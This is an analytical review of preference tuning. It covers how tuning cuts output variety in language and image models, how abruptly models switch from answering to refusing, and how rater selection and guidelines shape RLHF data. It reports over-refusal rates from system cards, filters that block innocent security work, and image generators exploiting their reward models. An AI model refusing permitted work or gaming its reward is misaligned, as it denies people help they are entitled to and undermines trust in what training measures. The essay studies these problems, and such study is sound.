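A model can score very well on variety even if half of what it writes is nonsense. In *NoveltyBench*, Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of distinct answers of any model listed above but had a lower utility than GPT-4o. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should count only variety among outputs of adequate quality, which they call effective semantic diversity.

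They tested this mainly with programs, because a computer can check them. Each of 108 prompts described a kind of input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. The models wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs. In a separate test with 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged the quality of the stories and how similar they were.

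The table compares Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and the Tülu models built on them, with and without preference tuning. It gives each difference in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the preference-tuned models were more varied.

| Comparison | Variety, ignoring quality | Variety, counting quality |
|---|---|---|
| Programs: base to preference-tuned | −2.29 | +1.29 |
| Programs: fine-tuned to preference-tuned | −1.86 | +0.77 |
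| Stories: base to preference-tuned | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| Stories: fine-tuned to preference-tuned | −2.39 | +1.54 |

Every comparison reverses once the measure accounts for quality. To see why, suppose a model writes 32 programs before preference tuning and 32 afterwards, with these invented results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 8 | 28 |
| Different programs among the valid ones | 7 | 14 |
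| Different programs as a share of valid ones | 88% | 50% |
| Different programs as a share of all 32 | 22% | 44% |

The tuned model repeats itself much more among its valid programs, but it produces so many of them that it still ends up with twice as many different ones. Its share of different valid programs is therefore lower when divided by the valid programs alone, but higher when divided by all the programs. Shypula and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. Preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among their valid programs than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they produced enough extra valid programs to more than make up for it.

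The better denominator depends on the use. A programmer who generates a large batch and throws away the failures benefits from the tuned model. Duplicates among the acceptable answers matter more to critics who worry that millions of readers will get much the same one. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers in their Olmo 3 experiments, a substantial part of the loss of diversity remained on most of their checkable tasks.

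The exact scores also depend on debatable choices. Shypula and colleagues adopted a formula that compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and failed 16 times would therefore score 52 per cent, while a model that wrote that program all 32 times would score zero.

For stories, the formula multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of each. Two stories that each score 0.9 for quality and have a difference of 0.3 get 0.24, while two that each score 0.5 and have a difference of 0.6 get 0.15, so the better pair gets the higher result despite being half as different. This makes the result sensitive to how the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rates quality, and it is itself a tuned model that may favour writing like its own.

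The study is also less informative about human feedback than the label "preference-tuned" suggests. Its largest gains over supervised fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning, and because the researchers didn't compare Tülu models with Meta's tuned ones, those gains come from Tülu 3. Its verifiable rewards would be expected to increase the share of working programs.

### Image generators

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Developers tune them on preferences much as they tune language models, using a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures.

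Researchers usually measure the variety of a tuned generator's output by comparing separate pictures. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), for example, averages the distances between pictures using LPIPS and DreamSim, two measures that compare images with a neural network. It reports that pushing the reward too high often makes the content unrecognizable and less diverse. These measures don't test literal interpolation, which is changing one picture smoothly into another. A tuned generator could still do that while giving every picture along the way the same style and lighting.

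Tuned image generators seem to converge on a look. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared pictures from several tuning methods after each had raised the reward by the same amount. Pictures from two existing methods, DDPO and AlignProp, had become much alike in style, background and sunlight. The researchers judged this by eye and were promoting a rival method, but matching the rewards makes the comparison fairer, since a method could otherwise keep more variety by training less.

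*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar results, including a single dominant style and pictures that are too bright throughout. It attributes them to biases in the reward model that training exaggerates. The proposed remedy is to learn a correction to the reward model's scores while the generator stays fixed, then tune the generator with the corrected scores. The paper reports more varied images with this method, which supports its diagnosis because the correction acts on the supposed cause.

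A KL penalty, the usual safeguard against exploiting the reward model, may not be enough for image models. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that some exploitation is inevitable and finds limits to what the penalty can do about it. The researchers instead change how a tuned Stable Diffusion model generates pictures, drawing on the original model's variety. In a user study, this improved both diversity and quality. Some of the lost variety could be recovered without retraining, much as it can by prompting a chatbot for several answers.

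Preference scores can also change who appears in generated pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) used a method called ReNO, which raises a picture's score by adjusting the noise it starts from, without changing the generator's weights. With two reward models trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, pictures of varied people converged on White subjects. Optimizing for reward also made the depictions more sexualized. The shift therefore came from optimizing the score, not from new training data or a filter. The experiment doesn't show how far a generator tuned on these scores would shift.

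It also does not show that the raters preferred White subjects. Reward models usually start from networks trained on large sets of images and text, and the same paper finds that their scores reflect how often things occur in the real world. Some of the bias may therefore predate the ratings. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of tuned video generators, addresses this by looking for gender and ethnicity bias first in the preference data, then in the reward models trained on it.

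The link to raters is clearer for attractiveness. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds that individual raters favour pictures of attractive faces and that four reward models trained on human preferences (PickScore, MPS and two versions of HPS) also score these pictures higher. The effect persists when the caption changes. It is weaker in ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic taste of any reward model in the study. The researchers consider this a plausible explanation, though the reward models differ in other ways too.

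## How sharp the line between answering and refusing is

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on requests paired with polite refusals, then rewarding it in later training for refusing the requests it should refuse. A person or program first has to decide which requests those are. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this as traditionally a yes-or-no decision at OpenAI, with the model expected to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones outright.

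### How a yes-or-no label makes an edge

Suppose that requests on some topic lie on a scale h from harmless to dangerous, and that the model's chance of refusing is

P(refuse) = σ(k(h − c)),

where c is the point at which it refuses half the time and k sets how steeply refusals rise. A written policy draws its line at c, and every training example follows the policy. Two requests that lie half a unit below and above c then get opposite labels. The average loss on them is −log σ(k/2), which is 0.47 at k = 1, 0.13 at k = 4 and 0.007 at k = 10. A steeper rise always lowers the loss, even though the two requests differ only slightly in harm. Training stops before k grows without limit, but it pushes towards an edge.

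Fine-tuning on labels from people who disagree makes the line less sharp. If 30 per cent of raters would refuse the milder request and 70 per cent the other, the model learns to refuse them 30 and 70 per cent of the time. Preference training can sharpen the line again. If the model starts out equally likely to answer or refuse, and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the formula for the best policy turns those shares into refusal rates of 0.02 and 99.98 per cent. A sharp line can therefore come from consistent labels, or from inconsistent ones combined with a weak KL penalty.

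The position of the edge also depends on wording. These invented requests are all harmless questions about computing, where a process is a running program and a child process is one that another program started:

1. How do I stop a process?
2. How do I end a process?
3. How do I terminate a process?
4. How do I kill a process?
5. How do I kill a child process?
6. How do I kill a child process without its parent noticing?

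The correct label for every question is "answer". But if "kill" and "child" appeared together in training mostly in requests labelled for refusal, the model may treat the last two questions as dangerous. Asking each question a few hundred times would show whether the refusal rate jumps between two neighbouring questions or rises gradually.

Standard tests don't use such a series. XSTest, which *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests and 200 unsafe ones. It shows how often a model refuses safe requests or answers unsafe ones, but shows little about how abruptly the model shifts from answering to refusing.

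Scoring can also hide replies that fall between answering and refusing. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology questions, uses a classifier that looks for strong refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of a reply, so a reply that declines one detail and then helps with the rest could count as a refusal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* labels refusal and harm separately, because a reply that doesn't refuse doesn't necessarily comply.

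### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often the models refused prompts on sensitive subjects that they ought to answer, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic also sent harmful requests and counted the replies that gave no help with the harm. It tested each model without added instructions, as developers use it through the API, and with the instructions used on the consumer site claude.ai.

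| Model | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, claude.ai | Harmless replies to harmful requests, API | Harmless replies to harmful requests, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

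These rates count against the idea that tuned models refuse anything that sounds sensitive, but they don't show that the line is gradual. A model with a perfectly sharp line would also refuse none of the benign test prompts if they all fell on the safe side of it. The prompts may also have become too easy, since Anthropic added harder, experimental tests to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

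The remaining errors tend to involve requests close to forbidden subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of benign requests, mostly ones about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that model's system card. In Anthropic's tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

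The claude.ai instructions have a similar effect. They raise the rate of harmless replies for every model in the table, and they raise over-refusal too. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for perception experiments, separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to say yes. The usual measure of the ability is

d′ = z(harmful requests handled harmlessly) − z(benign requests refused),

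where z converts a percentage into standard deviations. For Opus 5, d′ is about 4.9 without the instructions and 4.8 with them, and for Sonnet 5 it goes from 4.4 to 4.6. The instructions seem mainly to have made these two models more cautious. The calculation is rough, because a harmless reply need not be a refusal, but *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same general pattern. A few sentences of instructions can therefore move the line without any retraining.

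### Grading the reply instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues give an example of how abruptly a model could switch from answering to refusing under the older training. They asked o3, which OpenAI had trained to either answer or refuse, for the same information about igniting firework material from a distance, using two different wordings. It answered one in full and refused the other in a single sentence. The example doesn't show how o3 would respond to wordings between these two, but it does show that the model responded to the apparent intent of a request and not to what the answer would contain.

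OpenAI's replacement, safe completions, scores the reply. One reward model gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1 for how well it keeps to the written policy, with intermediate values for minor violations. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, which can be high for a direct answer or for useful alternatives. The reward is

r = h · s.

The invented scores below are for a request with both legitimate and harmful uses. The last column shows a yes-or-no reward when the label is "refuse".

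| Reply | h | s | h · s | Yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Answer with some risky details | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Overview without specifics | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 |

The yes-or-no reward scores the overview as low as the full answer, while the product reward scores it above every other response. When GPT-5, trained with the product reward, was given the wording that o3 had answered in full, it withheld the specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

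Even so, the new method replaces one large step between answering and refusing with several smaller ones, rather than a smooth slope. If the subject were more dangerous and the overview's safety score fell to 0.6, its reward would be 0.36 and the refusal with alternatives would earn more. With a small β, the model would switch almost completely from the overview to the refusal. The fine-tuning stage also uses three distinct categories: a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal with redirection. OpenAI's policy still sorts some requests by intent, because a user who announces a plan to hurt people should get a refusal even if the information is otherwise allowed.

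Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods in a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had another model grade the replies. On prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, the model trained on safe completions produced fewer policy violations. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, its replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a reply with safety advice gets the next one up.

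Reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy also preferred the new method. Three to five of them compared the two models' replies to each of 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30 per cent. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, and 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's.

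The unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the graders rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. These two released models differ in much besides safety training, so this comparison is less clean than the controlled one. But the controlled pair showed a similar shift towards milder failures on a wider set of prompts, as one would expect if training had led the model to give more partial help. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own method, and they are the closest thing to a direct experiment on the sharpness of the line. They suggest that the choice of training target produced much of that sharpness, since a different target reduced it.

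Other developers have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 finds that the model more often explained why a request was a problem, where the earlier Opus 4.8 would flatly decline. When it helped with part of a borderline request, it more often said what it was leaving out. Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a request about illegal drugs and then gave related practical details, which Anthropic counts as a failure. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives. Its method leaves the boundary of refusal where it is and changes only what the model writes when it refuses, so a more informative refusal is not in itself evidence that the boundary has softened.

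### One direction or eleven

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers can average the points for ordinary requests, average those for requests that a model should decline, and draw an arrow from the first average to the second.

According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controlled refusal. Moving the activations further along that direction made models refuse even harmless requests. The finding appeared to strongly support a single category of refusal inside the model, but it did not imply an abrupt boundary between answering and refusing, because a position along a direction can take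 any value.

Joad and colleagues looked at more kinds of refusal. They calculated eleven directions in each of three chat models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Six concern safety, content rules or professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do, such as having a body, and two concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from harmless prompts that look harmful.

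In Gemma 2, the directions for two different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees. Several pairs were almost at right angles. The safety directions were closer to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities. Refusal therefore has several related directions rather than strictly one, since two random directions in so large a space would have a similarity near zero.

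Part of the similarity may come from the method, because ten of the eleven directions start from the same pool of ordinary prompts. Even if the averages for every group of prompts differed from a common centre by equal amounts and in unrelated ways, two directions with the same starting point would have a similarity of 0.5.

Moving the activations gives better evidence that the directions share something. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unaltered model refused 50 per cent of each. They then pushed the model towards refusal along each direction in turn. In Gemma 2, every direction raised refusals to at least 92 per cent on both halves, so the model was refusing nearly everything, not recognizing harm better. The directions differed in the style of refusal. Some produced remarks about not being human, some produced short expressions of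 confusion, and others produced moral judgments or warnings about the law.

Joad and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they describe the effects as nearly identical. The direction for incomplete requests raised refusals to only 65 and 70 per cent in Llama 3 and left them at about 50 per cent in Qwen. Directions are also hard to tell apart once a model refuses almost everything, although the paper reports that refusals on the two halves rose together at weaker strengths too.

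To explain the common effect, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small set of features recurred across the kinds of refusal. More features, such as those linked to legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few kinds. Other tests in the paper suggest that refusals over missing information or abilities depend partly on components that the safety direction doesn't capture.

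This is more consistent with several overlapping categories that all contribute to one graded tendency to refuse than with a single category that has a sharp boundary. The sharpness users notice probably arises later, when the model has to start its reply with either "Sorry" or an answer. The evidence comes from models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers make no claim about much larger ones. They also measured the tendency at only one point, near the start of the reply, so the results can't show how it builds as the model reads a request.

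The geometry also doesn't show that human feedback created the tendency to refuse. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests and that fine-tuning seems to amplify an existing mechanism. Elsewhere they cite the same work as showing that this mechanism is much weaker in base models. Together, these findings suggest that post-training strengthened a distinction that the training text already contained.

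### Policies, AI feedback and filters

For refusals, the categories often come from a written policy. In OpenAI's method, each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a specification of what a reply may contain. A reasoning model writes example answers using the specification, and another model removes the unsafe ones. The model fine-tuned on these examples learns to apply the rules without being given them. During reinforcement learning, reward models score its replies. When o3 refused the question about fireworks, its written reasoning referred to a rule against instructions for weapons. The line there was a company's rule, which the model learned largely from AI-generated training data. In Yuan and colleagues' account, the human reviewers judged the results.

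Some refusals don't come from the chatbot's training. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle both text and images, distinguishes refusals where the system blocks a request and returns an error or nothing (system-level) from those where the model writes that it won't help (model-level). *RefusalBench* counts both as refusals, so its rates can't show how many refusals come from a model's own training.

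Anthropic's two September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has stricter filters for biology and cybersecurity. If Fable's filter blocks a request that Mythos would answer, no difference in human feedback can explain it. Anthropic also deliberately set the filters to separate categories of request. Users of Fable 5.1 may look for security flaws in a program's source code but not in its compiled form, because attackers more often do the latter. Anthropic accepts that this stops some innocent work. The over-refusal rates in its table leave these filters out, so users will meet more refusals than the table implies.

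Anthropic still uses some human ratings in training. The company says it hires crowd workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that post-training aims to make the model match the values in a written constitution. A refusal rate can't show whether those workers applied the company's rules or their own judgment.

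## Who the raters are and what their ratings record

A rating may express the rater's own taste or a company's rule, depending on whom the company hired and what it told them. Three early papers give these details. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) covers OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covers an early Anthropic assistant. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) covers models trained at Peking University with separate ratings for helpfulness and safety.

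| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 | About 20 supplied some 80% of the data | 70 |
| Hired through | Upwork and Scale AI | Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | An annotation company |
| Main selection test | Agreement with researchers | Quality of their conversations | 90% accuracy against researchers' answers |
| Reported agreement | 73% between raters | 63% with researchers | 69% (helpfulness) and 67% (safety) between raters |

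Agreement of 63 per cent is low, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, since someone choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree with another person half the time.

### Who did the rating

OpenAI tested candidate raters by having them flag sensitive text, rank answers, write replies to delicate requests and say which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. It looked for about 75 per cent agreement with its own researchers on flagging and ranking. It asked about cultural groups because it could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

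Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent, or about four people, and Americans made up 17 per cent. About three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and nobody was 65 or older.

Anthropic's researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They invited experienced workers in the United States to chat with the model and choose between its replies. They then looked at the 20 or so who produced most of the data and kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. Of the 28 selected workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and 23 were aged 25 to 44.

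The two companies' assistants therefore learned from quite different people, which earlier research suggests could matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites two such studies. Sap and colleagues found that people's beliefs and identities affect which texts they label toxic, and Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

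OpenAI tested how much its reward model depended on particular raters. It split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the raters they were trained on. Most of what they learned carried over to the new group. But all five groups had passed the same screening and worked for the same researchers, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict the choices of, say, retired people in Brazil.

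### What an agreement rate hides

If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

The rate at which raters agree is the collision probability again, applied to people's votes instead of models' answers. OpenAI's raters agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. That would happen if every pair of answers split them about 84 to 16, or if they were unanimous on 45 per cent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A majority vote would usually be a sensible summary in the first case, but in the second it would be arbitrary for more than half of the comparisons.

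We can't tell from OpenAI's training data which is closer to the truth, because the company saved money by having only one person rate most comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that having several people rate the same comparison would help find the questions on which a single model can't satisfy everyone.

### From varied judgments to one standard

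In this invented example, 100 candidates compare two replies to the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" Reply A sets out both sides, and reply B argues that eating meat is wrong.

1. Forced choice: 30 candidates clearly prefer A and 25 slightly prefer it, while 30 clearly prefer B and 15 slightly prefer it. Each has to pick one, so the record is 55 to 45.
2. Written guidelines: the company tells raters to favour balanced replies to moral questions. The 15 who slightly preferred B switch to A, as do 10 who clearly preferred it, and the record becomes 80 to 20.
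3. Selection for agreement: the company keeps candidates whose choices usually match those of its researchers, who follow the guidelines. Of the 80 who chose A, 60 pass, but only 5 of the 20 who chose B do. The record is now 60 to 5.

If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the formula for the best policy gives these results.

| Ratings used | Reply B at β = 1 | Reply B at β = 0.1 |
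|---|---|---|
| Forced choice only | 45% | 1 in 8 |
| With guidelines | 20% | 1 in a million |
| With guidelines and selection | 8% | 1 in 60 billion |

When the KL penalty is weak, optimization causes most of the narrowing, but guidelines and rater selection determine how large the majority in the ratings is and can also determine which side it favours. Even if 55 of the candidates had preferred B at first, the same guidelines could have produced a majority for A.

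InstructGPT's β was 0.02, lower than in either column. At that value, a 60 to 40 vote would become odds of about 640 million to one. The real model cannot have followed the formula exactly, partly because OpenAI mixed in ordinary next-token training. But Bai and colleagues found that scores from Anthropic's reward models for helpfulness came very close to matching the log-odds of the votes, as the formula assumes, at least on text like the models' training data.

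### Ties that disappear

The real projects handled close calls a little differently from the example. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives up to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI encouraged them to mark answers of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. Anthropic recorded how strongly raters preferred a reply, discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight.

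Many near-ties were therefore dropped from the data instead of being recorded as arbitrary votes. This avoids some noise, but it removes the most direct evidence that two answers were equally good. A reward model can still learn that two answers are equal if raters split evenly over them, but with one rater per comparison, the data contain no such split for any single pair.

### What the guidelines asked for

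The instructions OpenAI published for ranking InstructGPT's answers, which were for the final evaluation, put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. While collecting training data, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. The researchers let the model produce potentially harmful answers when users asked for them, and left refusals for later work. They already saw a risk that a model trained to refuse could also refuse harmless requests.

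Before OpenAI asked for refusals, it already had human ratings and RLHF, and in most cases its model followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. This weakens the claim that raters created the line between answering and refusing. Ratings can teach a model to refuse, but only if somebody decides that refusals should be rated above harmful answers.

Instructions to raters may also shape a model's ordinary answers. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this by changing the instructions.

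Bai and colleagues write that they mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Their more detailed instructions, however, told raters that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, be humbler on important or sensitive questions, and politely refuse requests for help with something highly inappropriate.

To collect data on harmlessness, the same raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and then chose the more harmful of two replies. The reward model learned to score the less harmful reply higher. Bai and colleagues think this method made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend asking raters for the better reply instead. When both replies are bad, the less harmful one may still be a poor example of how to handle the request.

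In *Safe RLHF*, the written categories were much more detailed. Raters checked each reply for 14 kinds of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The list includes terrorism and child abuse, but also adult content and "Controversial Topics, Politics". A reply with a slight problem in one category got the same label as one with serious problems in several.

Dai and colleagues then trained a cost model, which works like a reward model for harm, on both these labels and the raters' rankings. The part of its loss that comes from the labels is

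−log σ(s · C),

where C is the cost score and s is 1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a safe one. A reply exactly on the boundary, with C = 0, contributes a loss of 0.69. If the score moves two points to the correct side, the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore pushes replies away from the middle, and the scores on test data formed a safe cluster and a harmful one. The rankings still allow degrees of harm within each cluster. But the line at zero comes from a yes-or-no question that the researchers wrote.

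The ratings did have a large effect on behaviour. Raters marked 53 per cent of the model's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful before the three rounds of training, and 2.45 per cent afterwards.

### Selecting raters who agree

*Safe RLHF* also had the strictest selection. About 200 candidates took a test, and only the 70 who matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answers stayed. Afterwards, the researchers checked at least a tenth of every batch of ratings and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 per cent of the sample. They didn't demand complete agreement, partly because they thought doing so might introduce more of their own biases.

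Dai and colleagues report that raters agreed with each other only 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety. If two raters each match the same answers 90 per cent of the time, they must agree with each other at least 80 per cent of the time, so the check and the agreement rate can't measure the same thing. Perhaps the researchers saw each rating before they judged it and accepted any that seemed defensible, in which case the 90 per cent rule constrained the raters less than it appears to.

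Raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. When they had to give one overall preference covering both, they agreed only 61.65 per cent of the time, and the researchers' approval also fell below 80 per cent. The single rating apparently left raters to decide for themselves how to balance the two goals. With separate ratings, the training procedure set the balance instead, using a threshold that the researchers picked.

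At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues tried having raters review each other's conversations but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. People who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because their comparisons were harder. A company that dismissed raters with low scores would lose some of these people. Bai and colleagues did not select raters this way, so this cannot have narrowed their data.

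There is also evidence that screening changed little at OpenAI. The company hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the screened raters, and they also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3. If screening had selected unusually like-minded people, one would expect the screened raters to agree more often than the unscreened ones. Shared instructions may explain more of the agreement than selection does.

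### Are the ratings preferences at all?

Rules and selection can influence ratings, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect any preference at all. They draw on survey research, which has found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

The researchers looked for such ratings in PRISM, which contains people's scores for models' replies as well as the prompts that Karouzos and colleagues used to test Olmo 3, and in PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful prompts were. Both used scales of about 100 points. The researchers used an embedding model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

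| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 20% | 36% |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

The two percentages for PRISM can both be right only if the less consistent half of the raters supplied at most about a third of the pairs. The figure for the typical rater is probably based on very few pairs per person.

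In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57 per cent of the 44 cases as ratings without any underlying preference and 32 per cent as preferences formed on the spot. In one case of the second kind, a person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. The reply could seem fair or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. These percentages describe only inconsistent cases, not ratings in general.

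The PluriHarms analysis used seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters. In three of the pairs, the two prompts said the same thing in different words, yet 17 per cent of people's scores differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person scored two versions of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

The overall figure of 36 per cent is less convincing because, in the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a difference of 20 points could reflect good judgment. The counts are also inconsistent, as the detailed classification implies that 368 of the 673 pairs differed by at least 15 points, but the summary gives 240.

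### What happens when inconsistent raters leave

Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, which changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, so removing inconsistent raters makes the remaining group stricter.

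The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the amount by which filtering shifts the average, but the analysis gives them as the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves were equal in size, a company that removed the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

The scale may also partly explain the link between consistency and strictness, because someone who scores every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters would then favour people who find nearly every prompt harmful, whether or not their judgment is better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

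Even so, the result matters for refusals. A company may filter its raters for consistency as routine quality control, but doing so could change whether nearly a fifth of the prompts are judged acceptable or harmful, even if the written policy stays the same.

The researchers found little connection between raters' inconsistency and their demographic background, politics or psychological traits, so a company could not avoid the problem just by recruiting from different groups. Groups could still differ in the average scores they give while being equally inconsistent.

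The findings apply only partly to ordinary RLHF, which mostly uses comparisons. A person who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 10 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to a rude one. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that choosing between two concrete replies is sometimes easier, and that many judgments are probably stable when the replies clearly differ in quality. They used these two collections because in more widely used ones the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

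### Errors that do not average out

Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random inconsistency, but not of a shift that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained stress might cause such a shift by leading raters to prefer replies that immediately comfort and validate the user. Their paper offers a way to test this, but no data showing that it happens.

If a fraction f of the ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of reply by δ, the average preference for that kind of reply rises by f · δ. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 20 per cent and δ is 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the fitted reward gap grows by 0.12. At β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of giving the favoured reply rise by a factor of 3.3.

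Most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on people who rank replies. Changes in raters' preferences over a long shift would support the hypothesis that strain affects ratings, but companies keep the records needed to test this private. The same arithmetic applies to any influence that raters share, including an instruction to reward humility, though that instruction is at least on record.

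### From human to AI judgments

Even the early projects found that models could do some of the judging. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it had learned from the raters' choices. One plausible reason is that a model trained on many people's choices averages out some of their individual errors.

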